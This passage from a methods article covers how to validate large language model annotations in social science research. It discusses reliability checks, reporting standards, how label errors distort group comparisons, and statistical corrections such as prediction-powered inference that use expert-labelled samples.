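Some faults show up without expert labels, so it makes sense to look for them before using the development set. Halterman and Keith propose four such tests. One checks whether the model returns only labels that exist in the codebook. Another gives the model a definition copied from the codebook and asks for the matching label, which should be trivial. A third changes the order of the codebook's categories and checks whether the labels change. A model that fails these tests is unlikely to apply the codebook properly, but passing them is weak evidence that it will.

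Törnberg suggests running several paraphrases of a prompt on the same texts and calculating Krippendorff's alpha between the results. He describes this as a possible shortcut for judging reliability without a validation procedure. It can show that a prompt is unstable, but even with a stable prompt, the model may misread a rule the same way every time. Different models may also agree on a wrong label, but comparing their labels can help researchers decide which texts need an expert.

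*Validating Large Language Model Annotations* (Hansen, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, tests a label by checking whether the model can reproduce the text from it.

1. The model labels a passage, for example as negative in tone.
2. The model writes 100 new passages with that label, on a similar subject and of similar length and style.
3. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, and the researcher calculates the average cosine similarity, a measure of closeness in meaning, between the original and the 100 new passages.
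4. The researcher repeats this many times with a generated passage in place of the original. If the original's similarity is in the lowest 5% of the results, the test rejects the label.

The result counts only if the model passes two other tests. When it labels the passages it has written, it must recover the intended label at least 90% of the time, and passages written for different labels must be clearly distinguishable. These checks can expose a poor scale. Claude Sonnet 4.5 handled positive, neutral and negative well, but it recovered "mostly negative" only 7% of the time for passages based on a news article and 5% of the time for those based on a Reddit comment.

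Hansen then ran the test on 200 sentences from financial news that people had already labelled for sentiment. On sentences where all the human annotators had agreed, the test accepted 82% of the model's labels, and 92% matched the human label. On sentences with low human agreement, the figures were 68% and 65%. Even where the totals are similar, the test and the human labels can differ on which of the model's labels are wrong. The test accepted about half of the cases where the model answered "positive" and people answered "neutral". Hansen argues that the model may have picked up information relevant to share prices in some of these cases, which is plausible, but only a further expert reading could settle it.

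The test can reject good labels, and it does not work where a model refuses to write the texts, as with hate speech. It also misses errors that the model makes both when writing texts and when labelling them. Hansen considers these very unlikely, because the model would have to confuse labels when reading and make the opposite mistake when writing. This argument is convincing for positive and negative tone but less so for a codebook, since one model does both jobs and may misunderstand a definition consistently. A model that counts campaign rallies as protests, against the codebook, would write about rallies when asked for protests and then label its own texts as protests. The test is therefore better at finding vague labels than at showing that a model agrees with experts.

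### What to report

Readers need enough detail to repeat the labelling and to judge how much prompt selection raised the score. McLaren and colleagues ask researchers to report the model's name and version, its quantisation (how much its parameters have been compressed), the full prompt, the sampling settings, the number and source of any examples, the hardware, and the time and energy used. They don't ask how many prompts the researchers tried. A reporting checklist reproduced in *Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking* (2025) comes closer by including how researchers designed and selected their prompts and what data they used to develop them.

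For the test itself, the most useful details are:

- how many texts went into each set, how the team sampled them, and whether it kept documents or authors together
- who labelled the texts, and whether they had seen the model's answers
- how many prompts and models the team scored on each set, including the ones it abandoned
- how many times anyone scored the test set, and whether anything changed afterwards
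- the unchanged codebook's score on the same test texts
- the full confusion matrix, with an interval around the main figure.

A team can easily count the prompts it tried if it keeps the log that Fang and colleagues recommend, with the date, version and agreement for each revision. Kucuk and colleagues disclose both their number of attempts and their use of the test set during development. Test set use matters more, because a team can try any number of prompts without biasing the final test score if it never checks test scores along the way, but checking them even a few times can bias it.

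### When to test again

An agreement score applies only to the set-up that the team tested, so a new model version, prompt wording, output format or kind of text calls for a new check. Törnberg warns that companies sometimes update hosted models without notice and withdraw old versions, so a team may not know that its model has changed. Even the same open model can give different labels when run at a different numerical precision.

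*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed audit set, running the model on it before and after each version change, and reporting both results. The audit set can include unlabelled texts. If a new version changes the labels of 20 out of 1,000 unlabelled texts, accuracy on the 1,000 can have changed by at most 2 percentage points, because the other 980 labels are the same. The expert can read the 20 to find out which version was right. If 200 labels change, the team needs a new test.

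For a job that takes weeks, the team should run the audit set at the start and the end, store the labels, and record which version produced them. The team can reuse the labelled test set to check a new version if it has already decided to switch. If it uses the scores to choose among several new versions, it is selecting on the test set, so it should test the chosen version on some newly labelled texts.

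## What do the remaining errors do to conclusions drawn from the labels?

A model's labels can agree closely with an expert's and still lead to a wrong answer to the researcher's question. In the 1,000-report protest example, the model and the expert agreed on 94% of reports, but the model labelled 13% of all reports as protests when the true share was 10%. A study based on the model's labels would overstate protest coverage by 30%.

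The overcount arises because the model's false alarms outnumber the protests it misses. If π is the true share, then

reported share = recall × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

which here is 0.85 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.13. Labelling more reports doesn't help. With 10,000 reports, the 95% confidence interval around the model's figure would run from 12.3% to 13.7%, which excludes the true value.

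### Random and systematic error

Most studies compare groups, so it matters whether the model's error rates are the same in each group. Suppose 10% of newspaper A's reports and 20% of newspaper B's describe protests. If the model has a recall of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95 for both newspapers, it labels 13% of A's reports and 21% of B's as describing protests, so the difference shrinks from 10 points to 8. The shrinkage factor is recall + specificity − 1, here 0.80. Equal error rates make real differences look smaller, but they don't create a difference where none exists.

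Systematic errors can create a false difference between newspapers. Suppose 10% of the reports in both A and B are about protests, but B also covers many street festivals, which the model mistakes for protests. Its specificity is therefore 90% on B and 95% on A, while its sensitivity is 85% on both. The model would then label 17.5% of B's reports and 13% of A's as protests. With 2,000 reports from each newspaper, this difference would be statistically significant (p < 0.001).

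With scores on a scale, however, some errors don't bias the difference between two groups. If a model scores every student's goal one point too high, the average is wrong but the difference is right. Random noise that averages zero also leaves the difference right on average, though it widens the confidence interval.

Errors also matter when the label is used to explain something else, such as whether protest reports get more shares online. Only 65.4% of the reports the model flags are about protests, and 1.7% of the reports it doesn't flag are too. If the errors are unrelated to sharing, the measured gap in shares is 0.654 − 0.017 = 64% of the true gap.

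Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated three annotators labeling 10,000 patient records for a side effect of a drug. The drug's true effect in a logistic regression was 1.0.

| Annotator | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of all labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of side effects in treated patients, 1% in others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of side effects in treated patients, 30% in others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

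The least accurate annotator gave the best estimate of the drug's effect only because the simulation made the other two err in one group. This shows that a more accurate annotator can give a worse estimate, but it doesn't show how often real models err this way.

### Two published studies with new labels

Yang and Wang then relabelled the texts from two published studies with eight open-weight models and reran the original analyses. The first study was a randomised trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 pupils in the first and second grades. Based on trained raters' scores of the pupils' essays, the estimated effect on social studies writing was 0.44. All eight models' scores also gave a positive, significant effect, but a smaller one, ranging from 0.19 to 0.35. GPT-OSS-120B's scores correlated best with the raters' (0.73) but gave a fairly small effect, while Gemma 3 27B's, with a correlation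 of 0.65, gave the largest.

The second study tested whether Russian state television links officials to good economic news more often than to bad. In the original labels, from crowd workers, the difference was 0.24. Some models reproduced it, but two of the eight, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B, gave a difference with the opposite sign. Gemma and GPT-OSS-120B labeled half of the news fragments differently. This much disagreement probably means that the labels reflect different interpretations of attributing news to an official, and the crowd workers' interpretation isn't necessarily the right one. A researcher who used only one of these models would have had no warning that another could give the opposite result.

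### How often do the conclusions change?

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of this problem. It covers 37 annotation tasks from 21 published datasets, including party manifestos, tweets and survey answers. Eighteen models, from 1-billion-parameter ones to GPT-4o, labelled the texts with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels.

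The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses of the kind a social scientist might pose. Each one concerns whether a label is more common in one of two groups of texts, such as Conservative and Labour manifestos. They ran each test once with the human labels and once with each set of model labels, and counted a conclusion from the model labels as wrong whenever it differed from the one from the human labels at the 5% significance level.

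| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a difference that the human labels do not show | 26% | 26% | 8% |
| Misses a difference that the human labels show | 32% | 59% | 93% |
| Finds a significant difference in the opposite direction | 4% | 16% | 4% |
| Overall risk | 31% | 50% | 53% |

The overall risk is half the sum of the other three rows, which assumes that half of all hypotheses are true. The overall risk of 31% for the strongest models is therefore an average of two error rates, not the share of hypotheses that went wrong. Even when GPT-4o found the right direction, its estimate of the size of the difference was off by about 40% on average.

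Some of these errors are less serious than they sound. If the human labels give p = 0.04 and the model's give p = 0.06, only the first result is significant at the 5% level, although the evidence is nearly the same. Error rates approached 70% for results close to that threshold, but errors were also common far from it, so borderline cases don't explain all of them. A second team of human coders would also have reversed some conclusions, and without that comparison we can't say how much of the 31% comes from using a model.

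Baumann and colleagues also measured how often a dishonest researcher could get a false result by choosing the model and prompt. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. Some combination could hide a true difference in 98.1% of cases and reverse it in 68.3%. These figures depend on the number of combinations tried, which can reach 90 or more with 18 models and at least five prompts each. With only the seven best models, a false positive was still possible for 69.7% of hypotheses. An honest researcher who tries several prompts and keeps the one with the clearest result risks the same errors.

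The study also examined what predicts a wrong conclusion. Of the variation in risk that its analysis explained, the task accounted for 20.8%, accuracy for 7.7%, and the use of labelled examples and the level of detail in the prompt for well under 1%. But the analysis explained only 15% of the total variation, and it counts any benefit that a better prompt brings through higher accuracy as an effect of accuracy, so it doesn't show that the wording is unimportant.

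Agreement between human annotators did not predict the risk either. This is weak evidence, because Baumann and colleagues had removed the texts they disagreed on. Most of the tasks with an agreement figure therefore had a Krippendorff's alpha of exactly 1, which left little variation to relate to the risk.

### Newer models

In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) tested 20 models newer than those in that study, from GPT-5 Chat to Claude Opus 4.8, on two questions with known answers. One was how many of 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, which should be none. The other was how often the second of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, which is about half the time. They ran each model in 11 configurations that varied the prompt, the randomness settings and the number of texts per request.

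On the peer reviews, 23 of 197 usable results had at least 3% of reviews labelled as AI-written, which counted as a false effect. The highest share was 13%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 when it labelled ten reviews at a time. None of the five newest models reached 3% in any configuration.

The "false effects" on the diaries look like chance. Of 184 results, 44 reached the threshold of 53%, but a coin tossed 100 times gives 53 or more heads 31% of the time. Only two results reached 59%, the level that would be statistically significant with 100 pairs. The researchers also showed the two days in random order, so any bias a prompt gave a model towards one answer would mostly cancel out.

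Thomas and colleagues propose that a researcher publish the full analysis plan, including the prompt, and then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards, because nobody can tune a prompt to a model that doesn't exist yet. Of the configurations that gave a false effect on one model, 74% (reviews) and 73% (diaries) did not give one on the next model. The diary figure is about what chance would produce, since only 24% of all diary results crossed the threshold. The review figure is more informative, though it rests on 23 cases.

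The proposal is a sensible guard against selecting prompts by their results, and the average wait for a new model would have been about two weeks. But it does not prevent errors that successive models share, such as mistaking festivals for protests. The tests on newer models also had no groups to compare, so they don't show how often current models would change the conclusions in Baumann and colleagues' data.

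### Correcting an estimate with expert labels

If an expert labels a random sample of the corpus, the researcher can measure the model's error there and remove it from the estimate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this idea into a method that gives valid confidence intervals without any assumption about how good the model is. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, added a setting, λ, that controls how much the estimate relies on the model. For a simple share, the estimate is

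expert's share in the sample + λ × (model's share in the rest of the corpus − model's share in the sample)

When λ = 0, the researcher ignores the model, and when λ = 1, the researcher takes the model's share and subtracts the overcount seen in the sample.

Suppose the model flags 1,300 of 10,000 reports as protests, and an expert labels 500 chosen at random without seeing the model's answers. In those 500, the expert finds 54 protests (10.8%) and the model flags 68 (13.6%). Both identify 46 of the same reports, so the model missed 8 protests and wrongly flagged 22 reports. In the other 9,500 reports, the model flags 1,232 (13.0%). With λ = 1, the estimate is 10.8 + 13.0 − 13.6 = 10.2%. The model flags a slightly higher share of the sample than of the other reports, so the sample probably also has a slightly higher share of protests, and the formula lowers the expert's figure to correct for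 this.

To get the interval, the researcher computes Y − λf for each report in the sample, where Y is the expert's label and f the model's. The squared standard error is

Var(Y − λf) / n + λ² × Var(f) / N

with n = 500 and N = 9,500. The value of λ that minimises it is about 0.65 here.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model labels alone | 13.0% | 12.3% to 13.7% |
| 500 expert labels alone | 10.8% | 8.1% to 13.5% |
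| Corrected, λ = 1 | 10.2% | 7.9% to 12.4% |
| Corrected, λ = 0.65 | 10.4% | 8.5% to 12.3% |

The interval computed from the model's labels alone is the narrowest and the only one that misses the true value of 10%. The best corrected interval is as narrow as about 1,000 expert labels alone would give, so using the model's labels narrows the interval about as much as adding 500 expert labels would.

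How much the model helps depends on the correlation ρ between its labels and the expert's. In a very large corpus, using the correction with the best λ is equivalent to multiplying the number of expert labels by 1 / (1 − ρ²). For yes-no labels, ρ is usually close to Cohen's kappa, so a kappa of 0.5 is equivalent to having about a third more expert labels, 0.7 to having about twice as many, and 0.9 to having about five times as many.

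Choosing λ well matters most for rare classes. If only 1% of reports described protests, the same model would wrongly label so many other reports as protests that the interval with λ = 1 would be more than twice as wide as the interval from the expert labels alone. The best λ would be close to zero, and the model's labels would barely narrow the interval.

### Correcting a regression

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, extend the correction to regressions with a method called design-based supervised learning. It replaces each text's label with

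prediction + (R / p) × (expert label − prediction)

where R is 1 if an expert labelled the text and 0 if not, and p is the probability that the researcher would choose that text for expert labelling. In the protest example p = 500 / 10,000 = 0.05. In the simplest version, the prediction is the model's own label. An unread report keeps it, as does one where the expert agrees. A missed protest becomes 20 and a false alarm becomes −19. These values make no sense for a single report, but their average over the corpus is (1,300 + 8 × 20 − 22 × 20) / 10,000 = 10.2%, as before. The researcher then uses them as the outcome in the regression. In the full method, a second program learns the predictions from the expert-labelled texts, always from texts other than the one it is predicting.

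The method requires a known, nonzero p for every text. An expert can read a higher proportion of the flagged reports, as long as every unflagged one also has a chance of selection. A sample from last year's news can't correct this year's labels, because this year's reports had no chance of being selected. The method also handles labels only as the outcome, so it doesn't cover whether protest reports are shared more.

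In Egami and colleagues' simulation, labels that were 90% accurate gave 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. They also estimated how common each class was in published datasets, using 100 expert labels per dataset. On a misinformation task, their language model, Flan-UL2, was 78% accurate, and estimates from its labels alone were off by 9 points on average. Correcting these estimates with the expert labels removed the bias and cut the typical error to 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the expert labels alone. On tasks where Flan-UL2 was about 61% accurate or less, the correction was hardly better than using the expert labels alone. Flan-UL2 is weak by current standards, so a current model should help more.

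The team must compute the correction from texts it didn't use to tune its prompt. Suppose it had revised the prompt until the model flagged as many of the 500 reports as the expert did, but the model still overcounted elsewhere. The overcount measured in those 500 reports would be zero, so the correction would leave the wrong 13% almost unchanged. Thomas and colleagues add that a correction doesn't stop a researcher from trying many configurations and reporting the one that gives a significant result.

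### What the correction costs

A corrected estimate is less biased but also less certain, so researchers who use it will miss more real differences. For example, if two newspapers publish 5,000 reports each, with true protest shares of 10% and 14%, and an expert labels 250 reports from each, researchers could miss the difference between them.

| Method | Chance of detecting the difference |
|---|---|
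| Model labels alone | over 99% |
| Corrected | about 50% |
| Expert labels alone | 28% |

The model's labels look best because its errors here are the same for both newspapers. The labels would be just as likely to show the false difference caused by B's festivals.

Baumann and colleagues measured this trade-off for 21 ways of combining expert and model labels. Mixing the two without a correction left the false positive rate at 30% to 38%. Confidence-driven inference, which sends experts the texts that the model probably got wrong and then corrects for that choice, brought the rate down to the intended 5% with as few as 100 expert labels. Design-based supervised learning also reduced it substantially. But these corrections raised the share of real differences missed by up to 60 percentage points compared with the uncorrected mixtures.

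Their most surprising result is that 1,000 expert labels used alone gave the best balance of the two errors, with an overall risk of about 20%. In large samples, a correction with the best λ should in theory never do much worse than the expert labels it uses, but estimating the correction from a few hundred labels adds noise. Many of the models also agreed only weakly with the human labels, so their labels added little information. A team with a strong model and a kappa of 0.8 or more may well do better with the correction, but it should also compute the interval from its expert labels alone as a check.

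### Texts that have no single right label

The corrections treat the expert's labels as correct, so they reproduce the expert's mistakes. If the expert counts vigils as protests and vigils make up 2% of reports, the corrected share will settle near 12%, no matter how many labels the expert supplies.

Nakamura and colleagues argue that no true label exists where a text and its codebook allow more than one defensible label, so a correction estimates an undefined quantity. They propose marking such texts as ambiguous and reporting the range of results those texts allow. The lowest possible share of "yes" labels counts every ambiguous text as "no", and the highest counts every one as "yes".

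If 600 of 10,000 reports are ambiguous and 800 of the clear ones describe protests, the share of reports describing protests is between 8% and 14%, depending on how the ambiguous ones are classified. More expert labels would help estimate both limits more precisely, but the six-point gap would remain because the ambiguity comes from the codebook and the texts.

The researcher can find the ambiguous texts without anyone reading the whole corpus. Several models label every text, and the researcher provisionally marks those on which the models disagree. Experts judge a random sample for ambiguity, and the researcher adjusts the provisional marks with the formula that Egami and colleagues apply to labels. The experts can also correct the model's labels on clear texts in the sample. For a regression, the range contains every coefficient that a defensible labelling of the ambiguous texts could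 produce.

Such ranges are often too wide to settle a comparison. If 6% of the reports in each of two newspapers are ambiguous, and half of these are counted as protests, the newspapers might have protest shares of 10% and 14%. Depending on how the ambiguous reports are counted, the difference could be anywhere from −2 to +10 points. The extremes require counting every ambiguous report as a protest in one newspaper and none in the other, which no consistent coder would do. Nakamura and colleagues accept that the bounds may be uninformative when ambiguity is widespread, and treat them as an addition to a good codebook.

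The bounds also depend on which texts are judged ambiguous, and people may disagree about that. Nakamura and colleagues advise marking a text as ambiguous whenever a defensible alternative can't be ruled out, because missing an ambiguous text makes the range too narrow, whereas marking too many only widens it.

This dispute also affects how to read the 31%. Baumann and colleagues removed the texts on which annotators disagreed, which made it reasonable to treat the remaining labels as true. But this excluded many of the texts that, according to Nakamura and colleagues, have no true label.

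The choice between the two approaches depends on what the researcher wants to estimate. The corrections work well for estimating how many reports a particular expert would call protests, a question with a definite answer for every text. Whether a report describes a protest may have no definite answer if the codebook leaves cases open. A team with two experts can run the correction separately with each expert's labels. If one estimate is 10% and the other 13%, the gap shows how much the result depends on whose labels are used, which a single corrected interval would not show.
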